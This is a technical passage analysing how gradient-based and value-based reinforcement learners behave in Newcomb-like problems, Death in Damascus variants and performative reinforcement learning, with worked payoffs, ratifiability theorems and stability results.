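| p | Chance of a full box | J(p), smoothed cutoff | Full gradient | J(p), hard cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.000 | 5.00 | −5.0 | 5.00 |
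| 0.20 | 0.002 | 4.02 | −4.5 | 4.00 |
| 0.318 | 0.026 | 3.67 | 0 | 3.41 |
| 0.40 | 0.119 | 4.19 | +16.0 | 3.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 7.50 | +45.0 | 12.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.881 | 10.81 | +16.0 | 12.00 |
| 0.682 | 0.974 | 11.33 | 0 | 11.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.998 | 10.98 | −4.5 | 11.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 10.00 | −5.0 | 10.00 |

The gradient is zero where q(1 − q) = 0.025, which gives p = 0.318 and p = 0.682. With small steps, a search that starts below 0.318 ends at two-boxing with a reward of 5. A search that starts above 0.318, even at pure one-boxing, settles near 0.682 with a reward of 11.33. The slope of the response curve equals K/M at both zeros of the gradient, so Sjölander's equation for the best mixture is satisfied by the worst policy, p = 0.318, as well as the best, p = 0.682, and one also has to check whether a solution is a maximum or a minimum.

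A steeper curve raises the peak but narrows the range of p in which the predictor's response affects the search. At a steepness of 200, the peak is at p = 0.53 with a reward of 12.3, and the valley is at 0.47. A search that lowers p by about 0.1 per update can step from 0.55 to 0.45, skipping both points, and continue to two-boxing, so a very steep curve is little better than a hard cutoff for a search with finite steps.

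### A majority vote among copies

Neal describes a predictor that produces a smoothed cutoff naturally. It runs three simulations of the agent and goes with the majority. If each simulation one-boxes with probability p, the majority does so with probability

q(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With the traditional payoffs, the best policy is p = 0.999833, which averages eight cents more than the $1,000,000 from pure one-boxing. If only one of the three simulations two-boxes, the majority still one-boxes and the prediction doesn't change, so an agent that seldom two-boxes can occasionally collect the extra $1,000 at very little risk. The gain is larger when the payoffs are closer together. With payoffs of 10 and 5, the best policy is p = 0.908, which averages 10.22.

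Neal also considers the problem from the agent's own point of view. It could be any of the three simulations or the real participant, each with probability 1/4, and it expects the others to randomize as it does. As a simulation, its choice matters only if the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The average advantage of one-boxing is therefore

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000.

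This is a quarter of the full gradient, so it is zero at the same value of p. At that value, the agent has no reason to regret whichever action its random draw selects. A mixture can help only if the real and simulated participants can choose differently, so Neal concludes that they are not one person who necessarily makes a single choice.

Two-boxing is a second solution for the agent's reasoning, as it is for the search. At p = 0 the advantage of one-boxing is −$250, because a single one-boxing simulation can't change the result of the vote. An agent that expects its copies to two-box therefore has good reason to do the same. For the traditional payoffs, the valley between the two outcomes is at p = 0.000167, so almost any starting point leads to one-boxing, the better outcome. With payoffs of 10 and 5, the valley is at p = 0.092.

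Adding copies makes the curve steeper. With 39 copies voting, it is about as steep at p = 1/2 as the logistic curve above, but it remains a smooth function of p however many copies vote. Bell and colleagues defend their focus on continuous problems by pointing out that a predictor that estimates the action probabilities by sampling always responds continuously.

### Exploiting the form of the predictor

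In the smoothed example, full-gradient search produces an agent that two-boxes in almost a third of all rounds and earns more than a pure one-boxer. Full-gradient search therefore does not favor one-boxing as such. It produces one-boxing when the predictor samples one action, because each increase in the probability of two-boxing then lowers the probability of a full box by the same amount. If the predictor tolerates some two-boxing, the search finds a policy that two-boxes as much as the predictor tolerates.

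The resulting policy depends heavily on the details of the predictor. If the center of the logistic curve moved from 0.5 to 0.7, the policy trained at 0.682 would earn about 5.7, while a pure one-boxer would still earn nearly 10. The optimum for the hard cutoff, exactly p = 1/2, is even more fragile. If the predictor read p with symmetric errors, it would fill the box only half the time, and the reward would fall from 12.5 to 7.5. A designer who expects the predictor to change, or who knows its rule only roughly, might reasonably prefer p = 1. The search will select p = 1 only if its objective averages over the predictors the agent might meet.

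### When no best policy exists

Suppose the predictor fills the box only if p is strictly greater than 1/2. The reward is then 12.45 at p = 0.51 and 12.495 at p = 0.501, but only 2.5 at p = 0.5. Any policy above the cutoff can be improved by moving p slightly closer to 1/2, so there is no best policy. Bell and colleagues note that this can happen only in discontinuous problems. If the environment responds continuously, expected reward is a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of policies, so it must reach a maximum.

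Discontinuity can also remove the fixed points at which repeated retraining would stop. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, repeat an example in which a forecaster announces a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 1/2, at the cutoff. But a forecaster that keeps refitting to the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. No forecast is performatively stable, meaning that none is the best forecast of the outcome it produces. Such jumps occur in practice when people act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo mention public schools in Wisconsin, where the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff below which students receive extra help.

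They restore stability by letting the learner randomize over several models. In the example, it could forecast 1/2 half the time and a number slightly above 1/2 the other half. The outcomes would then be evenly split between 1 and 0. The mixture's squared error would be almost exactly 0.25, and no single forecast could get below 0.25 on those outcomes. Their main theorem gives a similar guarantee for any no-regret algorithm, however the environment responds.

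In Newcomb's problem, the same guarantee leads to two-boxing. Regret here compares the agent with the best single policy, holding the actual box contents fixed. Two-boxing would then have earned 5 more in every round where the agent one-boxed, so regret disappears only if the agent stops one-boxing. The LessWrong post reaches the opposite conclusion about low regret because its comparison lets the predictor respond to the alternative policy.

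### Perturbing the policy

When the derivative carries no information about the predictor, a search can still try other policies. The grid that Aryal and colleagues use would handle the hard cutoff because, if the candidates are spaced 0.1 apart, one of them is p = 0.5. But a grid with eleven values for each of ten parameters has about 26 billion points.

As in the standard problem, comparing two policies on either side of the current one takes less computation. At p = 0.45, these could be p = 0.35 and p = 0.55, whose expected rewards under the hard cutoff are 3.25 and 12.25. The estimated slope is then 9/0.2 = +45, although the derivative at 0.45 is −5. The estimate is the exact derivative of a different objective, the average of J over all policies within 0.1 of the current one. Perturbing the policy therefore smooths the cutoff even if the predictor reads p without error.

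The size of the perturbation determines where the search can start and where it ends. With perturbations of 0.1, a search with small steps can start at any p above 0.4 and climbs to about 0.6, where it earns 12. With perturbations of 0.3, it can start at any p above 0.2, but it settles near 0.8 and earns 11. The search could begin with wide perturbations and narrow them later, but it would still receive no signal if it started too far below the cutoff. Under Nozick's rule, a perturbation helps only if it lands exactly on p = 1.

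As before, if the predictor doesn't read each perturbed policy before filling the box, the estimated slope is −5. Smoothing can't replace the predictor's response. *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) shows that a stable point of a slightly smoothed problem is approximately stable in the original, but that stable points can lie far from the optimum. With the hard cutoff, for example, two-boxing is stable and earns 5, while the optimum earns 12.5.

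## Value-based learners on Newcomb-like bandits

A value-based learner estimates the reward from each action based on experience and favors the actions with the highest estimates, rather than adjusting its policy directly. Many standard reinforcement learning algorithms work this way. Bell and colleagues study what happens to these algorithms when the environment responds to the learner's policy. They prove limits on the policies such a learner can settle on and use simulations where they have no proof.

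### The environments and the learners

A Newcomblike decision process has a transition function T(s, a, π) and a reward function R(s, a, s′, π), where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and π the policy. Both functions are defined even for actions that π never takes, so we can ask what two-boxing would pay an agent that always one-boxes. The environment may respond to the policy in any way. Bell and colleagues contrast this with game theory, where the other players choose their best responses. Human drivers around an autonomous car, for instance, probably don't choose best responses to its policy, because they don't reason carefully about rare crashes.

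The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After receiving a reward r, the method called Q-learning replaces the old estimate with

(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

where α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next actions a′. In a bandit with γ = 0, the last term disappears and Q is just a weighted average of the rewards that the action has paid. SARSA, another common method, then becomes the same as Q-learning.

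The learner also needs a rule for choosing actions from its estimates. A softmax learner takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), so a lower temperature concentrates the probability on the action with the highest estimate. An ε-greedy learner takes that action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another one. Unless they state otherwise, Bell and colleagues let the temperature or ε shrink toward zero over time.

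An action's true value is its expected reward while the learner follows a given policy. In the Newcomb bandit, if the learner keeps one-boxing with probability p, its estimates approach 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing, the same values that policy iteration uses.

Bell and colleagues add an experiment to their example of autonomous cars. Each day, a car picks careful or aggressive driving at random, without the drivers around it knowing which. The experiment may favor careful driving because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer trips. Some of that measured benefit disappears once a whole fleet drives carefully and other drivers respond to its policy. The experiment compares the two actions while other drivers' expectations stay the same, and a value-based learner compares one-boxing with two-boxing in the same way, holding the prediction fixed.

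### Ratifiable decisions

The results depend on ratifiability, a concept from philosophy that Richard Jeffrey introduced in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes it as an equilibrium concept for individual choice. Schwarz defines an option as ratifiable if it maximizes expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Adding ratifiability as a requirement to causal decision theory was a popular proposal in the early 1980s, but Schwarz objects that the resulting rules often give no advice in the cases that motivated them.

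Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus problem shows the difficulty. Death will come tomorrow to whichever city he predicts the agent will be in, and the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Neither option is ratifiable, because whichever city the agent chooses, the other then looks safer.

Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. A policy is strongly ratifiable if it takes only actions that have the highest value while that policy is in force. In their version of Death in Damascus, the agent gets a reward of 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him. A policy that picks each city half the time gives both cities an expected reward of 5, so it is strongly ratifiable. It is also the best policy, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomize.

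Their main theorem is that if a learner's policy converges, the limit must be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that the learner is greedy in the limit (it almost always takes an action whose estimated value is highest or nearly highest) and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy converges to one that takes, with positive probability, some action whose true value is lower than the best by a fixed amount. The value estimates become accurate, so the estimate for this action eventually stays clearly below the estimate for the best one. Because the learner is greedy in the limit, its probability of taking the action shrinks to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

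Bell and colleagues show that the value estimates of Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA become accurate in the limit if the environment responds continuously to the policy and the learner stores its values in a table, uses suitable learning rates, and tries every action infinitely often. The theorem also covers neural networks whose estimates converge to the true values, but this convergence is not guaranteed.

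### Two-boxing and too little exploration

In the Newcomb bandit, two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing at every p. Any policy that sometimes one-boxes therefore sometimes takes an inferior action, and the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box. If a learner meets the theorem's conditions and converges, it must converge to this policy and get a reward of 5, although always one-boxing would get 10.

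A softmax learner approaches two-boxing as its temperature falls. If the temperature stays fixed and the estimates become accurate, the learner one-boxes with probability 1/(1 + e^(5/temperature)). At a temperature of 5, this probability is 0.269 and the average reward is 6.34. At a temperature of 1, the probability is 0.007 and the average reward is 5.03. The reward falls because cooling makes the learner take the action it rates highest more often.

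Bell and colleagues note that the Bellman optimality equation also fails here. It requires the value of the best policy to equal the value of the best action under that policy. The best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10, but a single act of two-boxing under that policy would earn 15.

A learner can avoid this outcome by exploring too little. Suppose it starts with both estimates at zero, one-boxes in the first round and receives 10. If it never explores, its estimate for two-boxing stays at zero and it one-boxes forever. Even some exploration may be too little. If ε falls as 1/t², where t is the number of rounds so far, a learner that still prefers one-boxing after 100 rounds has a 99% chance of never trying two-boxing again.

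For learners like this, Bell and colleagues prove a weaker theorem, which requires accurate estimates only for actions that the learner keeps trying. The limiting policy must be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes have the same value, though actions it never takes may be better. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including always one-boxing.

Some best policies fail even the weaker test. Bell and colleagues construct a bandit with two actions in which the expected rewards are

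- action 1: 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²;
- action 2: −100(p − 1/2)²,

where p is the probability of action 1. The best policy is p = 101/200. It takes both actions although action 1 is always worth 1 more, so no learner covered by either theorem can converge to it, however little it explores.

### A ratifiable policy may be out of reach

Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy. With two actions, a simpler argument is enough. Let g(p) be the value of action 1 minus that of action 2 when the agent takes action 1 with probability p. If g(0) is zero or negative, always taking action 2 is ratifiable. If g(1) is zero or positive, always taking action 1 is ratifiable. Otherwise, g(0) is positive and g(1) is negative. Because g is continuous, it equals zero at some p between 0 and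 1, and taking action 1 with that probability is ratifiable.

The argument depends on g being continuous. If Death went to the likelier city (and to Damascus in a tie), g would jump from +10 to −10 at p = 1/2 without passing through zero, and no policy would be ratifiable.

A learner may fail to reach a ratifiable policy that does exist. In the standard Death in Damascus, the only one is the even mixture, but an ε-greedy learner always puts most of its probability on one action. If it explores forever while ε shrinks, its policy can't converge. A softmax learner can hold an even mixture, so Bell and colleagues construct a harder case for it, called the Repellor Problem. It has three actions, with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃, and the expected reward of action i is

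πᵢ₊₁ + 4 · 13³ · πᵢ · B,

where action 4 means action 1. B is the product (π₁ − 1/4)(π₂ − 1/4)(π₃ − 1/4) if all three probabilities are at least 1/4, and zero otherwise. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. But if the learner takes one action slightly more often than this, that action's value rises by about five times the increase in its probability, so the learner takes it more often still. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely doesn't converge. The proof requires endless exploration, a learning rate that is the same for all actions, and a policy that becomes ever more sensitive to differences between the estimates. Softmax learners with a temperature that falls to zero meet the last requirement.

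In the Repellor Problem, the even mixture is ratifiable and earns more than any other policy, so ratifiability and reward do not conflict, but the learner still fails to learn it. The even mixture earns 2.03, while any policy outside the central region where B is positive earns at most 1/3.

### Convergence in Asymmetric Death in Damascus

In simulations, softmax learners often reach the ratifiable policy if the temperature falls slowly enough. Bell and colleagues test this on Asymmetric Death in Damascus, where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability a, the expected reward is 10a in Damascus and 5a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 5a in Aleppo. These are equal at a = 2/3, which is the only strongly ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an expected reward of 6.67. The asymmetry makes the result easier to interpret, because a softmax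 learner at a very high temperature goes to each city about half the time whatever it has learned.

The temperature after n rounds was n^(−k), so a larger k means faster cooling. Bell and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations for each k at multiples of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as convergent if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. This cutoff separates learners that reach the mixture, where Aleppo is worth 6.67, from learners stuck on Aleppo, where it is worth only 5.

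The learner converged reliably when cooling was slow enough. A graph of the success rate against k had a kink at k = 0.5, which extra runs near that point confirmed. Random error in an average of n rewards also shrinks as n^(−0.5), which may explain the kink. To hold the 2/3 mixture, the estimates for the two cities must differ by only 0.69 times the temperature. If the temperature falls faster than the random error, a chance difference can push nearly all the probability onto one city.

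### Learners that keep switching

A learner's action frequencies may converge even if its policy never does. For example, an ε-greedy learner could alternate between two cities forever and spend half its rounds in each. Assuming that the frequencies converge, Bell and colleagues prove three theorems about them for bandit learners that become almost deterministic.

First, actions with positive limiting frequencies must pay equally well when the agent always takes them. If there are several such actions, then whenever the agent is mostly taking one of them, some other action must be at least as good, because otherwise the learner would have no reason to switch. The last theorem concerns an action that the learner keeps trying but whose frequency falls to zero. If almost all the trials occur while the learner is mostly taking its frequent actions, the rare action must either look no better than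 they do in at least one of those situations or pay less than they do once it becomes the usual action.

In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 and always going to Damascus gives 0, so these conditions prevent an ε-greedy learner from visiting both with positive limiting frequency. The last theorem also rules out going to Damascus in almost every round. If the frequencies converge, the learner must therefore go to Aleppo in almost every round, and it gets 5 instead of the 6.67 that a softmax learner can reach.

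In Newcomb's problem, the same kind of switching can favor one-boxing. Suppose ε stays at 0.01 and the learner estimates each action's value as the average of its past payoffs. While the learner prefers one-boxing, the box is full in 99% of rounds, so one-boxing averages 9.9 and two-boxing 14.9. Occasional trials of two-boxing soon raise its estimate above that of one-boxing, and the learner switches to preferring two-boxing. The predictor then leaves the box empty in 99% of rounds, and two-boxing averages 5.1. After a round or two, the estimate for two-boxing falls back below that for one-boxing, and the learner returns to one-boxing.

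The estimate for two-boxing stays near 9.9 because for each exploratory trial that pays about 15, there is roughly one deliberate round that pays about 5. The learner one-boxes in about 98% of rounds and averages 9.9. A learner that two-boxes in all of its first rounds earns about 5, gets almost nothing when it occasionally one-boxes, and continues to two-box.

This doesn't contradict the main theorem, which applies only if the policy converges. If ε shrinks slowly enough that exploration never ends, the switching learner's policy keeps changing while its frequency of one-boxing approaches 1. A value-based learner must therefore two-box if it explores enough and its policy converges, but not in general. A learner that keeps switching may one-box almost all the time because its averages mix rewards from different policies.

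### Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors

The main conjectures concern a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent samples its move from the learner's policy. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. If the learner mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and paper has the highest value. Once the learner switches to paper, scissors becomes best, and then rock again.

Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax learners with slow cooling don't converge in this game. Simulations of five such learners, with a temperature of 1/log t and estimates equal to their average past rewards, support this conjecture. They also believe that even the action frequencies of an ε-greedy learner don't converge. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the learners moved from action to action at longer and longer intervals. In the introduction, Bell and colleagues list non-convergent frequencies among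 the paper's results, but in the later discussion they call this a belief without a rigorous proof. The theorems about frequencies don't rule out convergence, because equal frequencies for all three moves would satisfy their conditions.

The pattern has a precedent in game theory. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the other's past moves. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to converge in a game resembling rock-paper-scissors. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, explains that the players cycle through the moves in runs of exponentially growing length, and confirms this in a simulation. Fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but this version of rock-paper-scissors is far from zero-sum because the loser loses 10 while the winner gains only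 1.

### The same bandits under gradient search

Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient algorithms to future work, but their bandits are small enough that we can calculate what gradient search would do on them. As before, V(p, q) is the expected reward when the agent's probability is p and the predictor responds to q.

In Death in Damascus, let p and q be probabilities of choosing Damascus. The agent earns 10 if it and Death choose different cities, so

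V(p, q) = 10p(1 − q) + 10(1 − p)q.

Setting q = p gives J(p) = 20p(1 − p). The full gradient is 20 − 40p and the frozen-predictor gradient is 10 − 20p. Both move the search toward p = 1/2, where they are zero. In the asymmetric version, where a is again the probability of Aleppo, J(a) = 20a − 15a². The two gradients are 20 − 30a and 10 − 15a, and both lead to a = 2/3.

Swapping p and q leaves V unchanged, so the predictor's response contributes as much to the gradient as the agent's own action. Freezing the predictor therefore halves the gradient, which slows the search without changing its direction. Newcomb's problem lacks this symmetry, since the agent's action contributes −5 to the gradient and the prediction contributes +10.

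The Coordination Game has the same symmetry, but neither search is certain to find the best policy. The agent plays against an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. They earn 2 each if both choose action a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If p is the probability of a, then J(p) = 2p² + (1 − p)². The full gradient is 6p − 2 and the frozen-predictor gradient is 3p − 1, so both are negative below p = 1/3. A search that starts at p = 0.3 ends with b and earns 1, although a would earn 2. Including the predictor's response doesn't help a local search get past the minimum at p = 1/3. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* finds the best policy in this game, and in both versions of Death in Damascus, because it evaluates a grid of policies.

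In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, an agent facing its own policy is as likely to win as to lose. If W is the chance of a win, the expected reward is J = W − 10W = −9W. The uniform policy gives W = 1/3 and J = −3, the lowest value of any policy, yet it is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Always playing the same move guarantees a draw and earns 0.

Suppose the agent plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. The values of the moves are −2.7 for rock, −2.6 for paper and −3.7 for scissors. The frozen-predictor gradient therefore favors paper most, because paper beats the agent's most common move. The full gradient adds what the agent gains or loses when the opponent plays each move more often. The totals are −5.4 for rock and −6.3 for each of the others, so the full search moves toward rock until it plays only rock. The frozen-predictor search spirals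 away from the even mixture and then keeps cycling among the three moves.

In the bandit whose best policy is 101/200, J(p) = p − 100(p − 1/2)². Following the full gradient, 1 − 200(p − 1/2), leads to p = 0.505 and a reward of about 0.50 if the step size is below 0.01; larger steps overshoot the narrow peak. The frozen-predictor gradient is always +1, so a search that follows it from p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.002 passes the peak on its third update and continues to p = 1, where the reward is −24.

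The table compares all seven bandits, with the expected reward after each colon. The entries for value-based learners assume that the learners explore enough to meet the conditions of the main theorem.

| Bandit | Value-based learner | Frozen-predictor search | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | If it converges, two-boxing: 5 | Two-boxing: 5 | One-boxing: 10 |
| Death in Damascus | If it converges, each city 1/2: 5 | Each city 1/2: 5 | Each city 1/2: 5 |
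| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Slow softmax, Aleppo 2/3: 6.67 | Aleppo 2/3: 6.67 | Aleppo 2/3: 6.67 |
| Coordination Game | If it converges, a: 2, b: 1, or a with probability 1/3: 0.67 | b from below 1/3: 1; a from above: 2 | b from below 1/3: 1; a from above: 2 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Cycles in simulations | Cycles | One move: 0 |
| Repellor Problem | Softmax doesn't converge (proved) | Circles around the even mixture | Even mixture: 2.03 |
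| Best policy at 101/200 | If it converges, action 1: −24 | Action 1: −24 | Action 1 with probability 0.505: 0.50 |

### Transparent Newcomb and rarely visited states

When both boxes are transparent, the learner estimates action values separately for a full large box and an empty one. Suppose the large box holds 10 when full and the small box always holds 5. If the large box is full, one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing 15. If it is empty, they are worth 0 and 5. The policy affects how often each state occurs but not the payoff of each action in that state.

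As before, f and e are the probabilities of one-boxing on seeing a full box and an empty one, and the predictor fills the box with probability f. Suppose the policy converges with f above zero. The learner then sees a full box infinitely often, so by the theorem its response there must be ratifiable. Two-boxing gives 5 more in that state, so f must be zero, which contradicts the assumption. The policy can therefore converge only to f = 0. The box is then empty in nearly every round, and the same comparison gives e = 0. The learner ends with a reward of 5. Including future rewards in the objective doesn't help, because the next box depends on the policy and not on the action just taken, so both actions have the same future value.

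The switching that sustained one-boxing with an opaque box can't occur when the box is transparent. After two-boxing once with a full box, the learner estimates that, in the full state, two-boxing yields 15 and one-boxing yields 10. The predictor responds by showing it more empty boxes, but the rewards from those rounds only update the estimates for the empty state, so the estimate of 15 doesn't fall.

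Once the learner two-boxes, it rarely sees a full box. If ε = 0.01, the box is full in one round in a hundred, and the learner one-boxes when the box is full in only one round in ten thousand. If ε falls as 1/t, the learner sees a full box infinitely often but one-boxes in that state only finitely many times, so its estimate for that action may stay wrong forever. This error is harmless because if the learner overrated one-boxing enough to prefer it, the predictor would fill the box more often and the learner would soon correct its estimate.

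The error that persists is in the learner's response to an empty box. A learner that begins by one-boxing on a full box and never explores will always find the box full and earn 10. It has no data about an empty box, so its response there depends on its initial estimates. The theorems place no condition on states that the learner stops visiting. The full-gradient search left a similar gap when it stopped at e = 0.37, but a vanishing gradient caused that one.

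### Where the likeness to frozen-predictor search ends

With the predictor held fixed, a policy's expected reward is the average of its action values, weighted by the action probabilities. This average is highest if and only if all the probability is on the best actions, so frozen-predictor gradient ascent on the probabilities themselves stops only at strongly ratifiable policies. If rewards are nonnegative, frozen-predictor EM reweights actions by their values, so it leaves a policy unchanged whenever all the actions the policy uses have the same value, which is the definition of weak ratifiability. Always one-boxing is therefore a fixed point of frozen-predictor EM but not of the gradient search on p.

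The two kinds of learning can also cycle in similar ways. Frozen-predictor EM is a discrete version of the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary game theory in which an action's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. A value-based learner that acts on average past rewards is closer to fictitious play. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that a repeating sequence of moves is stable under one of these dynamics if and only if it is stable under the other. Their players choose separate strategies, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a game in which one policy plays both sides, but it suggests that cycling isn't limited to one update rule.

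The value-based learner stops behaving like a frozen-predictor search when its estimates lag behind its policy. The search uses the predictor's current response and always moves away from one-boxing. The ε-greedy learner pools rewards from before and after the predictor responds, so it can keep returning to one-boxing. It also jumps between nearly pure policies, so it can't hold the mixtures that a gradient search finds in Death in Damascus.

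It matters even more what the learner assigns values to. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that an agent that repeats whatever choice has brought high rewards in similar problems ends up following evidential decision theory. Bell and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by pointing out that such learners usually assign values to the same thing they choose, such as a whole policy, whereas their own learners choose a policy but assign values to actions. For example, a learner that assigns values to policies will choose to one-box if it has recorded average rewards of 10 for always one-boxing and 5 for always two-boxing.

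The predictor's design can have the same effect, since a predictor that foresees the action makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) found that unmodified reinforcement learning reached the maximum-expected-utility solution in Newcomb's problem, which on the usual reading is one-boxing, in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. Predicting from the agent's previous action also creates such a process. One-boxing then gives up 5 now and gains 10 in the next round, so a Q-learner that explores enough learns to prefer it if γ is above 0.5.

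When the predictor reads the policy itself, a learner could train a network to predict expected reward from the policy's parameters instead of estimating action values. Bell and colleagues mention early work on such networks in ordinary environments and note that this approach avoids the failures of action values in principle, but they leave open how practical it would be.

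## A grid world that responds to the deployed policy

Performative reinforcement learning studies larger problems of the same kind as the Newcomb bandit, in which rewards and transitions change with the policy the learner deploys. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) introduced the framework, building on performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions change the data they are later judged on. One of the paper's examples is a recommender system that changes who uses a platform and how they use it. Basu and colleagues add the example of a bank whose loan approval rate gradually shifts the average credit score of its future applicants.

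Basu and colleagues credit Bell and colleagues with first proposing an environment that responds to the deployed policy. Mandal and colleagues also cite that work but set it aside because, as they read it, its environments respond non-deterministically and so give no notion of equilibrium. This understates the connection, because in a bandit a strongly ratifiable policy is exactly what Mandal and colleagues call a performatively stable one.

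### Optimal and stable policies

Let V(π, π′) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in an environment that has responded to policy π′. This extends the earlier V(p, q) to problems with many states. A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximizes V(π, π), its expected discounted reward after the environment has responded to it. It is performatively stable if no other policy would have a higher expected discounted reward in the environment that π produced.

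Full-gradient search does gradient ascent on V(π, π), which is highest at an optimal policy. Frozen-predictor search adjusts only the first π and stops at any stable policy it reaches. In the Newcomb bandit, the optimal policy is one-boxing, which earns 10, while two-boxing is stable and earns 5.

Mandal and colleagues illustrate the difference with one state and two actions. If the agent takes action a with probability θ, then a pays 1/2 − εθ and b pays 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a positive number below 1/4. Let φ be the probability to which the environment has responded. The expected reward per step is

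V(θ, φ) = θ(1/2 − εφ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εφ) = 1/2 + εφ(1 − 2θ).

Whenever φ is above zero, the best response is θ = 0. The only stable policy is therefore θ = 0, which earns 1/2. Setting φ = θ gives

J(θ) = 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ².

The full gradient, ε(1 − 4θ), is zero at θ = 1/4, where the reward is 1/2 + ε/4 − ε/8 = 1/2 + ε/8. Following the frozen-predictor gradient, −2εθ, from there moves θ back to 0. At the optimum, the agent takes the worse action a quarter of the time because this raises the reward for the better action.

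The gain is small, 0.025 per step for ε = 0.2. Mandal and colleagues prove that a suitably regularized form of retraining approaches the optimum as the environment becomes less sensitive to the policy. Newcomb's predictor is far from that limit, because the chance of a full box rises as fast as p.

Stability doesn't guarantee a good result in forecasting either. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes work by Oesterheld and colleagues on forecasts that influence their own outcomes. In most such cases, at least one possible forecast would come out exactly right, but its score can still be arbitrarily bad.

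### When repeated retraining converges

Repeated retraining alternates between deploying a policy and computing the best policy for the environment that results. In the Newcomb bandit it reaches two-boxing in one round, but in other environments the policy may never settle. To guarantee convergence, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty from the objective. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squares of d(s, a), the discounted expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Retraining then converges to a policy that is stable for the penalized objective, provided that

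λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

Here S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p limit how fast the rewards and transitions can change with d.

In the Newcomb bandit, S = 1, γ = 0, ε_r = 10 and ε_p = 0, so the convergence condition requires λ > 240. At λ = 240, the best response to any prediction is p = 0.49, which earns 7.45. This beats two-boxing, but only because the penalty pushes the policy toward using both actions equally. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since retraining also converges here without a penalty.

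Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a grid world where several agents share control of an actor that has to reach a goal. The learner, called the principal, picks a direction at each step. The other agents, called followers, can let the move stand or override it by majority vote. The penalty per visit is 0.01 for an ordinary cell, 0.02 for some cells and 0.5 for a hazard. A follower that intervenes receives an additional penalty of 0.05.

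Whenever the principal deploys a new policy, the followers calculate the value of each possible response on an altered copy of the grid. They then choose a response by a softmax rule, where a parameter β sets how strongly they favor the best one. The followers take the predictor's role because they respond to the principal's policy before the actor moves.

With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge at β = 200, where the followers' response changes abruptly with the principal's policy. At β = 10, it converged only if λ was large enough.

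In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks what a learner can achieve without such limits on the environment's sensitivity. The learner may now use a mixture of policies, drawing one at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the one drawn. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would earn more, on average, in the environments the mixture produces. Local stability is a weaker condition, under which changes of action are evaluated only one state at a time, with each state weighted by how often the deployed policies visit it.

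Mandal proves that a simple algorithm reaches local stability in any environment, even a discontinuous one. In each state, the algorithm repeatedly shifts probability toward actions with higher values. After T rounds, the remaining gap is at most a constant times 1/√T.

Global stability is not always possible. Mandal's counterexample is a chain of stages, each with the same two actions. In one version of the environment the first action is always safe, and in the other the second is. The unsafe action may end the run, and an agent receives a reward only if it survives every stage. The deployed policy determines which version the agent faces, and it is always the one in which that policy does worse.

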